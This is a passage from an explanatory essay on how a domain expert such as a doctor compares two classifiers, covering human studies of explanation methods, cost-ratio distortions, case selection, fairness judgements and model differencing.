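| Cleaned training data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by held-out accuracy would pick the wrong classifier. The participants were online workers who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each saw up to six documents, with up to six highlighted words per classifier, and then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions, with 100 people in each. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes, and the documents were chosen either at random or by submodular pick.

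People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions. They did better with LIME than with the simpler method, and much better with submodular pick than with random documents. A simulation gave similar results. The researchers trained pairs of classifiers whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1 points on validation data but by at least five points on test data. A program then chose between the two classifiers in each pair by counting predictions that depended on features known to be useless. It chose most accurately with LIME and submodular pick.

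This is good evidence that explanations can reveal a flaw that doesn't show in the test score. But the flaw was easy to spot, because anyone can tell that "Posting" and "Host" have nothing to do with religion. A radiologist who sees a highlighted patch at the edge of a lung may not know whether it is an artefact or an early sign of disease.

### Two image networks with the same correct answers

*Grad-CAM* (2016) presents a way to draw a heat map over an image showing which regions contributed to a prediction. A late layer of an image network detects many visual patterns and maps where each one occurs. The method measures how strongly the score for a class, such as "cat", responds to each pattern. It then adds up the maps, weighted by these responses, and keeps only the positive values. A sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, combines the heat map with Guided Backpropagation, an older method that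 shows finer detail.

The researchers showed 54 online workers heat maps from two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet. VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20 on the test images. To separate the explanations from the answers, they used only images that both networks had classified correctly. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to +2, where +1 meant that VGG-16 was slightly more reliable and +2 clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.00 for heat maps made with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 for those made with Guided Grad-CAM.

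People recognised the more accurate network even though both had given the same correct answers. But the experiment used only one pair of networks, and the better one may have produced tidier heat maps. Someone who always preferred the tidier picture would then have looked like a good judge of reliability. The experiment can't show whether people were judging reliability or just preferred tidier maps, because it had no pair in which the worse network produced the tidier ones.

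*Grad-CAM++* (2017) showed 13 people heat maps for 250 images and asked which of two maps described the object better. Both maps came from the same network, VGG-16, and differed only in how they were drawn. The newer method scored 109.69 and the older one 56.08, which corresponds to about 44% and 22% of the images, with no clear preference on the rest. The paper interprets this as greater trust in the network. If that is right, changing how the maps are drawn can raise trust in a classifier that has not changed.

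### When explanations did not help people choose

The results were much weaker when Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, asked people which of two text classifiers was more reasonable. They trained a good network and a worse one for each of two kinds of text. For product reviews, the worse network trained for only one pass through the data, while the good one needed eight. For abstracts of scientific papers, the worse network learned from a narrow part of each field, such as only quantum physics for the class "physics". The good networks had F1 scores (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines misses and false alarms) of 0.90 and 0.94, and the worse ones had 0.81 and 0.85.

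In each question, a participant saw one text that both networks had put in the same class, with the three most important words or phrases highlighted for each network. Choosing the better network scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if hesitant. Choosing the worse network scored −1 or −0.5, and "no preference" scored 0, so guessing would average 0. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested seven explanation methods on 100 texts of each kind, along with two controls that highlighted words or phrases at random.

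On the product reviews, all averages lay between −0.07 and 0.07, and the best method did not differ significantly from the random controls. Three people answered each question, and they agreed with one another barely more often than by chance. On the scientific abstracts, the best average, 0.12, came from a method that traces the network's output back through its layers and highlights phrases. This method scored 0.24 when both networks had classified the text correctly and −0.01 when both were wrong. LIME averaged 0.03.

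Two differences may explain why people did so much better in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. One of the classifiers there relied on obviously irrelevant words, which a network trained too briefly may not do. Participants also saw several documents before choosing, so they could combine weak hints, whereas Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked for a separate judgement on each text. Explanations therefore seem useful for catching a classifier that relies on obviously irrelevant cues, but there is little evidence that they help people tell a good classifier from a mediocre one.

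Some of the choices had little to do with the networks. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that when two explanations were about equally sensible, people preferred the one with more highlighted text. People also penalized phrases that broke off in odd places, such as one that ran from the end of one sentence into the next. A method based on decision trees tended to highlight fewer phrases for the better network because that network relied on a few relevant ones. The method scored −0.22 on correctly classified abstracts, meaning that people using it tended to prefer the worse network, possibly because that network's explanations were longer.

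### How reasons distort the trade-off weight

Hiranandani and colleagues mention interpretable machine learning as one reason it is becoming common for a single expert to compare classifiers. They also allow the person running the session to show either the classifiers or their confusion matrices, whichever is more convenient. The two are equivalent if only the confusion matrix matters, as they assume, but the difference can be large for a doctor who has seen explanations of the predictions.

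In an invented example, a doctor considers one missed melanoma as bad as nine false alarms. She compares five pairs of classifiers. In each pair, a sensitive classifier finds ten more melanomas per 1,000 patients than a strict one but raises more false alarms. If she sees only error counts, she chooses the sensitive classifier whenever it raises fewer than 90 extra false alarms, because she considers ten missed melanomas as bad as 90 false alarms.

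Now suppose she also sees explanations, and the sensitive classifiers' explanations highlight the ruler that dermatologists sometimes place beside a suspicious mole. She dislikes this as much as 50 additional false alarms. The sensitive classifier's advantage falls from 90 to 40, and two of her choices change.

| Extra false alarms | Extra false alarms per additional melanoma found | Choice from error counts | Choice with explanations |
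|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| 60 | 6 | Sensitive | Strict |
| 80 | 8 | Sensitive | Strict |
| 120 | 12 | Strict | Strict |
| 200 | 20 | Strict | Strict |

We can infer from the third column that her cost ratio is between 8 and 12, which is correct. We would infer from the fourth that it is between 3 and 6. The explanations have made her appear to care about half as much about missed melanomas as she really does.

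In general, if her true cost ratio is c, her dislike of the reasons is worth r false alarms, and the sensitive classifier finds d more melanomas, her choices look like those of someone with a cost ratio of

c − r/d.

Here the cost ratio comes out as 9 − 50/10 = 4. A classifier built for that ratio flags patients whose probability is at least 20%, but the doctor wanted to flag everyone from 10% upwards. Because of the ruler, patients between 10% and 20% would go home without further tests.

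The formula also shows that the distortion grows as the classifiers' errors become more similar. If the sensitive classifier found 50 more melanomas, the apparent ratio would be 8, close to the truth. If it found only five more, the apparent ratio would be −1, and the doctor would choose the strict classifier no matter how few extra false alarms the sensitive one raised. Pairs whose errors differ only slightly are useful for estimating the weight precisely, but a dislike of rulers also distorts their apparent ratio the most.

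Repeating the questions would not reveal the problem, because all five answers in the last column fit a single cost ratio and the doctor would give them again next week. The problem shows up if the ruler is sometimes among the strict classifier's reasons. Her apparent ratio in those pairs is 9 + 5 = 14, so she accepts 12 extra false alarms per melanoma in one pair and refuses six in another. No single cost ratio allows both, so something besides errors must be affecting her choices. Whoever prepares the session should therefore make sure that the more attractive explanations don't always belong to the same side of the trade-off.

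### What the doctor may mean by her choice

One reason the doctor may object to the ruler is that she expects the classifier to make more errors elsewhere. If dermatologists at her own clinic don't use rulers, she may think the sensitive classifier will find only four or five more melanomas there, instead of the ten in the test. Her cost ratio is still nine false alarms per melanoma, but this expectation alone would lead her to make the same five choices. The mistake is in the error counts, which come from the wrong population. The participants who chose between the two religion classifiers were in this position, because they had to predict which would do better in the real world.

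The expert may also object to the reason for a prediction, even if the errors stay the same. A judge may refuse to use a classifier that relies on a defendant's race, whatever its error rates, and a doctor may want to be able to justify a biopsy to the patient. In these cases, the expert has an objective besides the errors.

The expert may also have reacted to the display, because one explanation had more highlighted text or a tidier heat map. In that case, we would learn nothing from her choice about which errors she cares about or what she thinks of the classifiers' reasons.

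One can't tell these meanings apart from the answers to the comparison queries, but it can help to ask the doctor directly, "If both classifiers made exactly the same errors in your clinic next year, would you still prefer this one?" If she says no, she was predicting errors, but if she says yes, she may have a genuine second objective or may simply like the display. To find out which, one can show her two explanations of the same classifier drawn by different methods, as in the experiment with 13 people. If she also firmly prefers one of these, the display is influencing her.

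### Adding a term for reasons

If the doctor does have a second objective, the builder can include it in the score by adding a term r·R, similar to the terms that Bhateja and colleagues use for money and time. R is 1 if the classifier's reasons are acceptable and 0 otherwise, and r is the number of false alarms that acceptable reasons are worth to the doctor. The builder can then estimate the cost ratio from pairs in which both classifiers have acceptable reasons, and r from pairs in which only one does.

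In the melanoma example, the first set of choices puts the cost ratio between 8 and 12. The second set shows that ten melanomas minus r are worth between 30 and 60 false alarms. Together, they put r between 20 and 90. This range includes the true value of 50 but is wide, and narrowing it would take more questions.

The harder problem is to define R. A classifier may rely on the ruler for 3% of patients or for 60%, and the doctor may mind its use of a ruler less than its use of a patient's postcode. Someone has to turn her opinion of many explanations into a number, and that number will be wrong if the explanation method highlights the wrong features. Including R is also a mistake if she objected to the ruler only because she expected it to cause errors. Once the builder has measured the errors at her clinic, the counts already include the ruler's effect, and a separate penalty would count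 it twice.

### Asking about reasons first and rates afterwards

A simpler remedy is to separate the two questions. The doctor first looks at explanations and marks the features that a classifier should not use. The builder repairs or discards the classifiers that use them. After that, the doctor compares error counts without seeing any explanations.

The first step makes good use of explanations, because people can spot bad features and builders can then remove them. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to mark irrelevant words in the explanations of the worse religion classifier, then retrained it without those words. After three rounds of about four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the new web pages. In *Grad-CAM*, heat maps showed that a network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses was using faces and hairstyles. The researchers then found that 78%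 of the doctors in its training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, the network's accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

In the second step, both classifiers in a pair can be the same repaired model with two different thresholds. Both then give each patient the same probability, with the same explanation, so the doctor compares only their errors. Any doubts the doctor still has about the model apply equally to both, so they don't affect the choice.

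A drawback of this separation is that it treats reasons as a condition that a classifier must meet. If a doctor rules out every classifier that uses postcodes, she may reject one that would have found many more cancers and never find out. The builder should show her the error counts of the best classifier she has ruled out and ask whether she wants to keep the rule.

### Cues that nobody is looking for

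Both remedies assume that the explanations show what the classifier uses and that the doctor notices it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with networks they had trained to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed the reliance by adding the cue to images that lacked it. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue switched more than 85% of its predictions to the class associated with that cue, and as sound if each cue switched fewer than 10%.

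Then 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them knew in advance about possible irrelevant cues. They saw either no explanation, a heat map, a score for how much the prediction depended on a named concept such as stripes (TCAV), or the training images that had influenced the prediction most. The table shows the median ratings.

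| Display | Sound, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Sound, with warning | Flawed, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the concept scores led people to reject the flawed classifier, and only when people were given a warning. The heat maps also often highlighted the cue when the network did not rely on it, which could lead a doctor to reject a sound classifier.

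The result is a little less discouraging for someone choosing between two classifiers. People who saw heat maps or concept scores without a warning gave the sound classifier a median rating of 4 and the flawed one a median of 3, so they might have preferred the sound one in a direct comparison. However, the study did not include direct comparisons, and a one-point difference between medians is weak evidence.

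In a more encouraging experiment from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken machine learning courses. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. These students already knew that classifiers can rely on irrelevant cues, and snow is easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations were much worse at revealing a blurred background.

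A later paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), replies that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and proposes a measure for comparing different types of explanation on this task. But a doctor still has to notice the cue in the explanation. It is safer to ask hospital staff before the session which tags, rulers and scanners appear in the images, and then test for each one directly. Adebayo and colleagues test for a cue without explanations by adding it to images that lack it and counting how many predictions change. This check finds only cues that somebody thought of, but it doesn't depend on anyone reading a heat map correctly.

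### Methods that give different reasons

Different explanation methods can also give different reasons for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work, and 21 of them had often come across such disagreements. The researchers also compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on both the identity and the rank of less than 10% of the most important features. But on images divided into patches, LIME and SHAP agreed on about 95% of the top features.

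When researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of answers the practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or said they had no rule. Doctors are unlikely to have a better way of choosing between conflicting explanations.

Both classifiers need explanations from the same method, or the expert may be comparing the methods instead of the classifiers. Even then, a different method might have reversed her choice. To check, one can show her some pairs again with a second method and discard the choices that change. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training classifiers so that explanation methods agree about them. This removes the confusion, but the methods can agree and still be wrong. The training also changes the classifier, so its errors have to be counted again.

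### Explanations that hide or persuade

A classifier's supplier sometimes has an interest in the doctor's verdict. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard et al., 2019) showed that a classifier that decides by race or gender alone can be made to produce innocent-looking explanations. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. A classifier that hides its bias this way still discriminates in its predictions on real people, so an independent tester can also detect the discrimination without explanations, by comparing predictions and error rates between groups.

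Honest explanations can also mislead people. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), 1,626 people judged beer reviews or book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People did better with the advice than either they or the system did alone. Adding explanations did not help significantly more than showing only how confident the system was. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, which helped when the advice was right and did harm when it was wrong.

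In a pilot study with beer reviews, the harm was smaller when the display highlighted words for both possible answers instead of only the predicted one. Bansal and colleagues then tried a display that highlighted both only when the system was unsure, but it did not significantly improve people's results either.

These people were deciding whether to take advice on single cases rather than comparing two systems. But a doctor who compares classifiers using cases with explanations faces the same risk if she doesn't know the true diagnoses. A persuasive explanation can make a wrong prediction look right, so she may credit the classifier for an error. Printing the true diagnosis next to each prediction prevents this.

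## Showing selected cases on which two classifiers differ

A doctor can also compare two classifiers by looking at real patients' cases, which Lopes de Souza and colleagues recommend for people who may find proportions hard to compare. For each patient, she sees a photograph of the mole, the confirmed diagnosis and each classifier's answer. She then decides which classifier did better on the whole set. Cases also contain information that rates leave out. A doctor can't tell from a count of five missed melanomas whether the next check-up would have caught them, but she may be able to tell from the patients' records.

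An expert can't form an opinion by looking through a hundred patients' cases, let alone 10,000, so somebody has to pick a few. Submodular pick doesn't help, because it chooses cases for the features they illustrate, regardless of which classifier was right.

### How the selection can decide the answer

If there are only two classes and two classifiers disagree about a patient, exactly one of them is right. Whoever chooses which disagreements to show therefore also determines how many of the cases shown each classifier gets right.

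In the clinic with 100 patients, classifier A found three more cancers than B and raised eight more false alarms. Suppose A flags everyone B flags. Then the two disagree only about the 11 patients whom A alone flags, three with cancer and eight without. A doctor who considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm should prefer B, because finding three more cancers is worth six more false alarms to her and A raises eight. But if she sees only some of the 11 patients, her answer depends on which ones.

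| Patients shown | Cancers only A finds | False alarms only A raises | Her choice | What the choice implies about her cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All disagreements | 3 | 8 | B | Below 2.7 |
| Equal numbers | 3 | 3 | A | Above 1 |
| Cancers only | 3 | 0 | A | Nothing |
| False alarms only | 0 | 3 | B | Nothing |

The last column uses only the patients shown, and every entry is correct for a doctor whose cost ratio is 2. Selecting cases therefore does no harm as long as the doctor judges only the patients shown and the calculation uses the same patients. But if the builder combines her choice from the second row with the error counts for the whole clinic, he will wrongly conclude that her ratio is above 2.7. The doctor can make the same mistake. If she takes the six patients for a fair sample, she will think that A raises one false alarm for each additional cancer it finds, and she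 may recommend it for a clinic where she would want B.

Leaving out the 89 patients on whom the classifiers agree makes both look worse, though it doesn't change the difference in how many patients each gets right. A classifies 86 of the 100 patients correctly and B classifies 91 correctly. Of the 11 patients on whom they disagree, A gets three right and B gets eight. A doctor who sees only these 11 may decide that neither classifier is fit for use, so the display should mention the other 89.

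### Classifiers that may give several answers

Lopes de Souza and colleagues choose cases to measure how much precision a user will give up to avoid errors. Their classifiers can give several classes when a case is uncertain, for example "melanoma or harmless mole". A longer answer is more likely to include the correct class but is less useful.

Some of these comparisons are easy. A right answer is better than a wrong one, and if two answers are both right and one lists everything in the other plus more, the shorter one is better. Others are harder. If a picture shows a car, a user may prefer an answer listing three vehicles to a shorter one listing a car and an animal. If both answers are wrong, the user may still prefer the longer one because it at least shows that the prediction was uncertain.

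The score that Lopes de Souza and colleagues use leaves out these complications. An answer that lists n classes scores

(θ + (1 − θ)/n) · 1/n

if the true class is among them, and 0 if it isn't. The parameter θ lies between 1 and 3 and expresses how much imprecision the user tolerates. A correct single answer scores 1 whatever θ is. A correct pair scores (θ + 1)/4, which is 0.5 at θ = 1, 0.75 at θ = 2 and 1 at θ = 3.

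At the lower limit, θ = 1, the expected score of a pair is half the sum of the two classes' probabilities. This never exceeds the larger of the two probabilities, so naming a second class can't raise the expected score. At the upper limit, θ = 3, a correct pair scores as much as a correct single answer, so naming a second class never lowers the expected score. Between these limits, θ works much like a threshold. At θ = 2, for example, a pair has a higher expected score than a single answer whenever the second class is more than a third as probable as the first.

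To learn something about θ from a user's choice, one needs the value at which the two classifiers tie. Let nᵢ be the share of the cases shown for which the first classifier lists i classes including the right one, and let mᵢ be the same share for the second classifier. They tie when

Σ (nᵢ − mᵢ) · (θ(i − 1) + 1)/i² = 0,

where the sum runs over all answer lengths i. Solving for θ gives

θ = [Σ (mᵢ − nᵢ)/i²] / [Σ (nᵢ − mᵢ)(i − 1)/i²].

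Anyone who implements this from the paper should know that one of its printed versions of the solution has the wrong sign.

In the paper's example, a precise classifier gives a correct single answer in 80% of cases and is wrong in the rest. A cautious one gives a correct single answer in 65% of cases and a pair that includes the correct answer in 20%. The classifiers tie when 0.80 = 0.65 + 0.20 · (θ + 1)/4, which gives θ = 2. A user therefore has a θ below 2 if they prefer the precise classifier and above 2 if they prefer the cautious one.

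Suppose the example has 100 cases, and the cautious classifier differs from the precise one only by sometimes adding a class to the precise one's answer. In 15 cases it adds an unnecessary second class to an answer that was already right, and in five it adds the right class to a wrong answer. At θ = 2, each unnecessary addition lowers the score by 0.25 and each correct addition raises it by 0.75, so the 15 losses cancel out the five gains.

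### Adding cases until the classifiers tie

Three unnecessary additions and one rescue have the same ratio as 15 and five, so four well-chosen cases can ask the same question as 100. Lopes de Souza and colleagues' algorithm looks for such a set among real test cases:

1. It sets a target for θ in the middle of the range that is still possible, which is 2 at the start.
2. It draws a case at random and computes the θ at which the classifiers would tie if that case joined the set.
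3. It keeps the case if this value is at least as close to the target as the previous one was, and otherwise discards it.
4. It stops when the value is within a chosen tolerance of the target, and the user then sees the set.

Suppose the first case is an unnecessary addition. On that case alone, the classifiers tie at θ = 3. The next case, a rescue, moves the tie to 1. This is as far from the target of 2 as before, so the algorithm keeps the case. Another rescue would move the tie to 0.33, farther from the target, so the algorithm discards it. Two more unnecessary additions move the tie to 1.67 and then to 2, which completes the set.

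The user's answer rules out half of the range, as in binary search, and the algorithm builds a new set for the middle of the remaining half. If the user preferred the precise classifier, the next target is 1.5, so the new set contains five unnecessary additions and three rescues.

Lopes de Souza and colleagues tried this on six datasets. Four were tables, on wine quality, types of glass, heart disease and students' success, and two were images, of clothing and handwritten digits. With a tolerance of 0.05, each query needed between 4 and 12 cases. A user would have looked at 32 to 42 cases over the five queries they list for each dataset. The random draws sometimes got stuck, so they allowed up to 50 attempts at each set, and the procedure then reached the right value on every dataset.

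A program with θ set to 1.4 simulated the users, answering every query exactly as the formula requires. The experiment therefore shows that suitable sets of cases exist and that a computer can find them. It is unknown whether a person would notice that five unnecessary additions slightly outweigh three rescues. The classifiers also have to be neither too bad nor too good. Lopes de Souza and colleagues expect users to lose interest in comparing bad ones, and very good ones make few errors that caution could rescue.

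The score also treats all classes alike. The distinction between melanoma and a harmless mole counts the same as that between a harmless mole and a wart, although a doctor would act very differently on the two. Lopes de Souza and colleagues say that errors with catastrophic consequences need a richer score. The same algorithm could compare misses with false alarms by adding patients until the two classifiers tie when one miss counts as much as a chosen number of false alarms. If that number is 9, the set needs at least ten patients, nine healthy and one with cancer. If it is 66, the set needs at least 67. Either set can contain just one cancer patient, and if her tumour is aggressive, the doctor's answer is about aggressive tumours. Selected cases are therefore better suited to comparing errors of similar importance, while error counts are better suited to a disease for which one miss outweighs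 dozens of false alarms.

### Ten people and two algorithms

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, showed cases to real people to find out which definition of fairness they hold. Each question showed ten hypothetical people, with their race, gender and true outcome, and two equally accurate algorithms' predictions for them. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory. The algorithms predicted crime in one scenario and skin cancer in the other.

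In an invented question of this kind, four of five women and two of five men have cancer. Algorithm 1 flags all six, along with one healthy woman and one healthy man. Algorithm 2 flags both men with cancer but only two of the four women with cancer. Each algorithm is right about eight of the ten people. The table applies the four definitions that Srivastava and colleagues tested, each of which requires some share to be equal between groups.

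| Definition | Share that should be equal | Algorithm 1 (women, men) | Algorithm 2 (women, men) | More discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | People flagged | 100%, 60% | 40%, 40% | Algorithm 1 |
| Error parity | People judged wrongly | 20%, 20% | 40%, 0% | Algorithm 2 |
| False discovery parity | Flagged people who are healthy | 20%, 33% | 0%, 0% | Algorithm 1 |
| False negative parity | Sick people missed | 0%, 0% | 50%, 0% | Algorithm 2 |

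If a participant picks Algorithm 1, the first and third definitions become more likely, and the next question should separate those two. A program chose that question. It first gave each definition a probability of one quarter, then updated the probabilities after every answer. It allowed for mistakes by assuming that people are more likely to choose according to their definition when the two algorithms differ strongly on it.

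To pick the next question, the program computed how concentrated the probabilities would be, on average, after the answer. It measured concentration by the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.25 when all four definitions are equally likely, 0.5 when two equally likely ones remain and 1 when only one is left. It then asked whichever of the 9,262 possible questions had the largest expected increase in this sum. In simulations, identifying a definition took at least 600 random questions, but only about 20 chosen this way.

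Srivastava and colleagues asked 100 online workers per scenario up to 20 questions each. They had expected people to care about false positives and false negatives in the crime scenario and about equal accuracy in the cancer scenario. Instead, demographic parity fitted 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, counting only matches to which the program gave a probability above 80%. Another 14% in the crime scenario and 24% in the cancer scenario fitted none of the four definitions.

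Demographic parity is a strange standard for detecting cancer. In the invented question, the algorithm that misses cancer in two women satisfies it, while the one that finds every cancer does not. Participants' choices may match it because the share of people flagged is the easiest thing to see. A participant who compares the predictions and ignores the true outcomes will appear to support demographic parity, whatever she thinks about fairness.

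Srivastava and colleagues checked for this by showing 20 people per scenario a second display that printed the disparities under all four definitions. Demographic parity still fitted 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. They report a majority in both scenarios, but 9 of 20 is less than half. When they replaced demographic parity with two other definitions, about half of the 50 participants in each scenario matched none of the listed definitions. They take this as support for their main result, but the same thing would happen if many people followed no single definition.

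A person can find an algorithm more discriminatory and still want a hospital to use it, so a builder can't infer from judgments of discrimination alone which algorithm people would want used. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues asked which of three algorithms was morally preferable. The first was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, the second for 90% and 92%, and the third for 86% of both. More people put accuracy ahead of equality when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu. But the third algorithm was less accurate for both women and men than the other two, so people who chose it gave up accuracy for everyone to get equality. Only the choice between the first two traded one group's accuracy against the other's. Choosing the second over the first lowered accuracy by seven percentage points for men and raised it by one for women.

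### Later challenges to demographic parity

Two of the three researchers soon questioned whether any definition on their list was adequate. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2019), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness*, showed online workers pairs of defendants and asked which one deserved leniency more and which would benefit more from the algorithm's decision. They used each person's 55 answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to different facts about a defendant. People took race, gender, age and criminal history into account, whereas the usual definitions consider only group membership, the true outcome and the prediction. Researchers can't find a new definition by asking people to choose among four existing ones.

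Demographic parity also plays a smaller role in studies that let people choose their own definitions. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), which asked people to rank fairness definitions for credit ratings, at least ten participants ranked a definition other than demographic parity first. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants most often chose counterfactual fairness (31 times), which requires that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. Their second most frequent choice was a definition of their own making (28 times). These participants chose among named definitions rather than between algorithms shown on ten people, so the difference could come from the format as well as from what people believe.

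In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that background information can reverse people's judgement of which system is fairer. They asked 85 people, recruited through university mailing lists and data science groups, to rate the fairness of systems that predict cancer in two racial groups. In one question, a model trained only on the first group was 88% accurate and a model trained only on the second was 78% accurate. The participants then rated three joint systems, with accuracies of 88% for both groups, 83% for both, and 88% and 78%. Participants preferred equal accuracy when the results of the two separate models were equal or missing. When those results differed, they rated the system that kept the difference as fairer, especially if the first group had supplied more of the training data.

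This experiment was about equal accuracy, so it doesn't directly contradict the result on demographic parity. But it shows how much people's judgement of two systems can depend on whether they are shown a particular fact. Participants who see ten people on a screen aren't told why the groups differ, so they have to supply an explanation themselves.

### Describing the differences as rules

One can also describe the kind of patient on whom two classifiers disagree, instead of showing individual patients. *What Changed?* (Nair, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) mentions a system for predicting hospital readmissions that staff had learned to trust for elderly patients. An update improved its overall accuracy but introduced errors for those patients. The error totals would have favoured the new version, but a rule such as "the versions differ for patients over 75" would have helped the staff see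 which predictions to check.

Nair and colleagues approximate each classifier by a short set of rules, such as "age over 50 and blood pressure over 140". Two classifiers that behave almost identically can have very different rules, because many combinations of features describe the same people. To prevent this, the method penalises the second set for leaving out a rule from the first, then pairs the most similar rules from the two sets. It measures similarity either by the rules' wording or by the number of people who satisfy both rules, as a share of those who satisfy at least one.

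In an example with income data, two classifiers had accuracies of 80% and 84%. Two of their rules matched, and the more accurate classifier had four rules that the other lacked. Nair and colleagues also tested the method on seven datasets by changing the labels of records that satisfied one rule, retraining the classifier and checking whether the comparison identified that rule as changed. The comparison almost always identified the rule when they changed most of the labels and kept the penalty small.

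*Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) approximates both classifiers with a single decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a case. The two classifiers share the first questions and split into separate branches further down. Where these branches lead to different answers, the path through the tree gives a rule describing cases on which the classifiers disagree. In the paper's breast cancer example, one rule covers cases where one measurement is between 116.05 and 118.85 and another is below 0.1.

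Sharing the first questions made the descriptions much shorter. Across 13 datasets, the method needed 21 rules on average, against 337 for two separate trees, but it found fewer of the disagreements. For one pair of classifiers, 18 rules covered 88% of the disagreements, and 96% of the cases that matched them were disagreements. For another pair, the rules covered only 2% of the disagreements, and only 10% of the cases that matched them were disagreements. This is no better than picking cases at random, because those classifiers disagreed on 11% of all cases.

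*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) describes a third model trained only to predict whether the other two disagree. In Haldar and colleagues' tests, a single tree trained this way produced somewhat fewer rules, but it doesn't show how each classifier reaches its answer.

Neither Nair and colleagues nor Haldar and colleagues report a test with human participants, so their results don't show whether such rules help anyone choose between classifiers. The rules also need features that people can read, such as age or blood pressure, and Haldar and colleagues leave images and text as an open problem. The method works without the true diagnoses, so a rule describing where the classifiers disagree doesn't show which one is right. A doctor who learns that A flags more patients over 70 still needs to know how many of those patients have cancer.

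If both classifiers are the same model with different thresholds, they disagree on exactly those patients whose predicted probability lies between the two thresholds, so finding these patients requires no rules.

### Choosing the cases for a session

Lopes de Souza and colleagues base their warning about one-sided selections on logic, not experiments, and the procedure below is likewise based on the arithmetic above.

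1. Write the selection rule before looking at any cases. It should state which patients are eligible and how many of each kind the doctor will see, and a program should then draw them at random. Someone who picks by hand will tend to remember the most dramatic cancers.
2. Sort the disagreements by which classifier was right, and include some of each. If rules describe where the classifiers differ, draw patients from every region they cover and also from the disagreements they miss.
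3. Keep the true proportions if the cases fit on the screen, as the clinic's three cancers and eight false alarms do. If they don't fit, tell the doctor that the proportions have changed and print the real numbers. In the screening example, three women with cancer might stand for 15 and six healthy women for 990.
4. Tell the doctor whether to judge only the patients she sees or everyone they stand for, and use the same numbers when computing her cost ratio.
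5. Save the rule, the list of cases and the doctor's answer together.

The fourth step matters most when the proportions have changed. The doctor might choose A after seeing those nine women. Her cost ratio is then above 2 if she was judging only those nine, but above 66 if she had the whole screening programme in mind.

Someone else can use the saved rule to draw new patients in the same numbers and ask the doctor again which classifier she prefers. If her answer changes, she may have been reacting to particular patients. For example, the first set may have contained aggressive tumours and the second slow-growing ones, in which case she should be asked about each type separately.

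## Choosing the pairs and computing the weights

A single comparison, such as the doctor's choice between A and B in the clinic, gives only an upper or a lower bound on her cost ratio. To narrow the ratio down with few questions, the builder must know which pairs are possible and which to ask about next.

### Which confusion matrices are achievable

Each classifier is a point on a graph, with its true positives on the horizontal axis and its true negatives on the vertical axis. If 50 of every 100 patients have cancer, a classifier that flags everyone is at (50, 0) and one that flags nobody is at (0, 50). A perfect classifier would be at (50, 50), which is possible only if the data separate sick and healthy patients completely.

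Hiranandani and colleagues work out the shape of the achievable region. It is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two achievable classifiers is also achievable, because one can toss a weighted coin for each patient to decide which classifier to use. Its upper edge consists of the classifiers that flag everyone whose probability of cancer is above some threshold. Among classifiers that flag 30 patients, for example, the one that flags the 30 with the highest probabilities finds the most cancers, since any other choice replaces a likelier patient with a less likely one.

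The edge is curved because the trade-off between the two errors changes along it. Raising the threshold slightly above t clears more patients, a share t of whom have cancer, so the classifier gains (1 − t)/t true negatives for each true positive it loses. This ratio is nine at a threshold of 10%, one at 50% and a quarter at 80%. If there are patients at every level of probability, the ratio changes continuously and the edge has no straight stretches.

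If a doctor's score is linear, points of equal score lie on a straight line, and her best achievable classifier is where the highest such line touches the curve. The curve's exchange rate at that point equals her cost ratio, so finding her favourite point gives the ratio.

The builder doesn't know whether the expert's score is linear. If it is, her exchange rate is the same everywhere, and the builder could also ask her about impossible classifiers. If her exchange rate varies, asking about a nearly perfect classifier measures it where no real classifier will operate. An impossible classifier also has no cases or explanations to show her.

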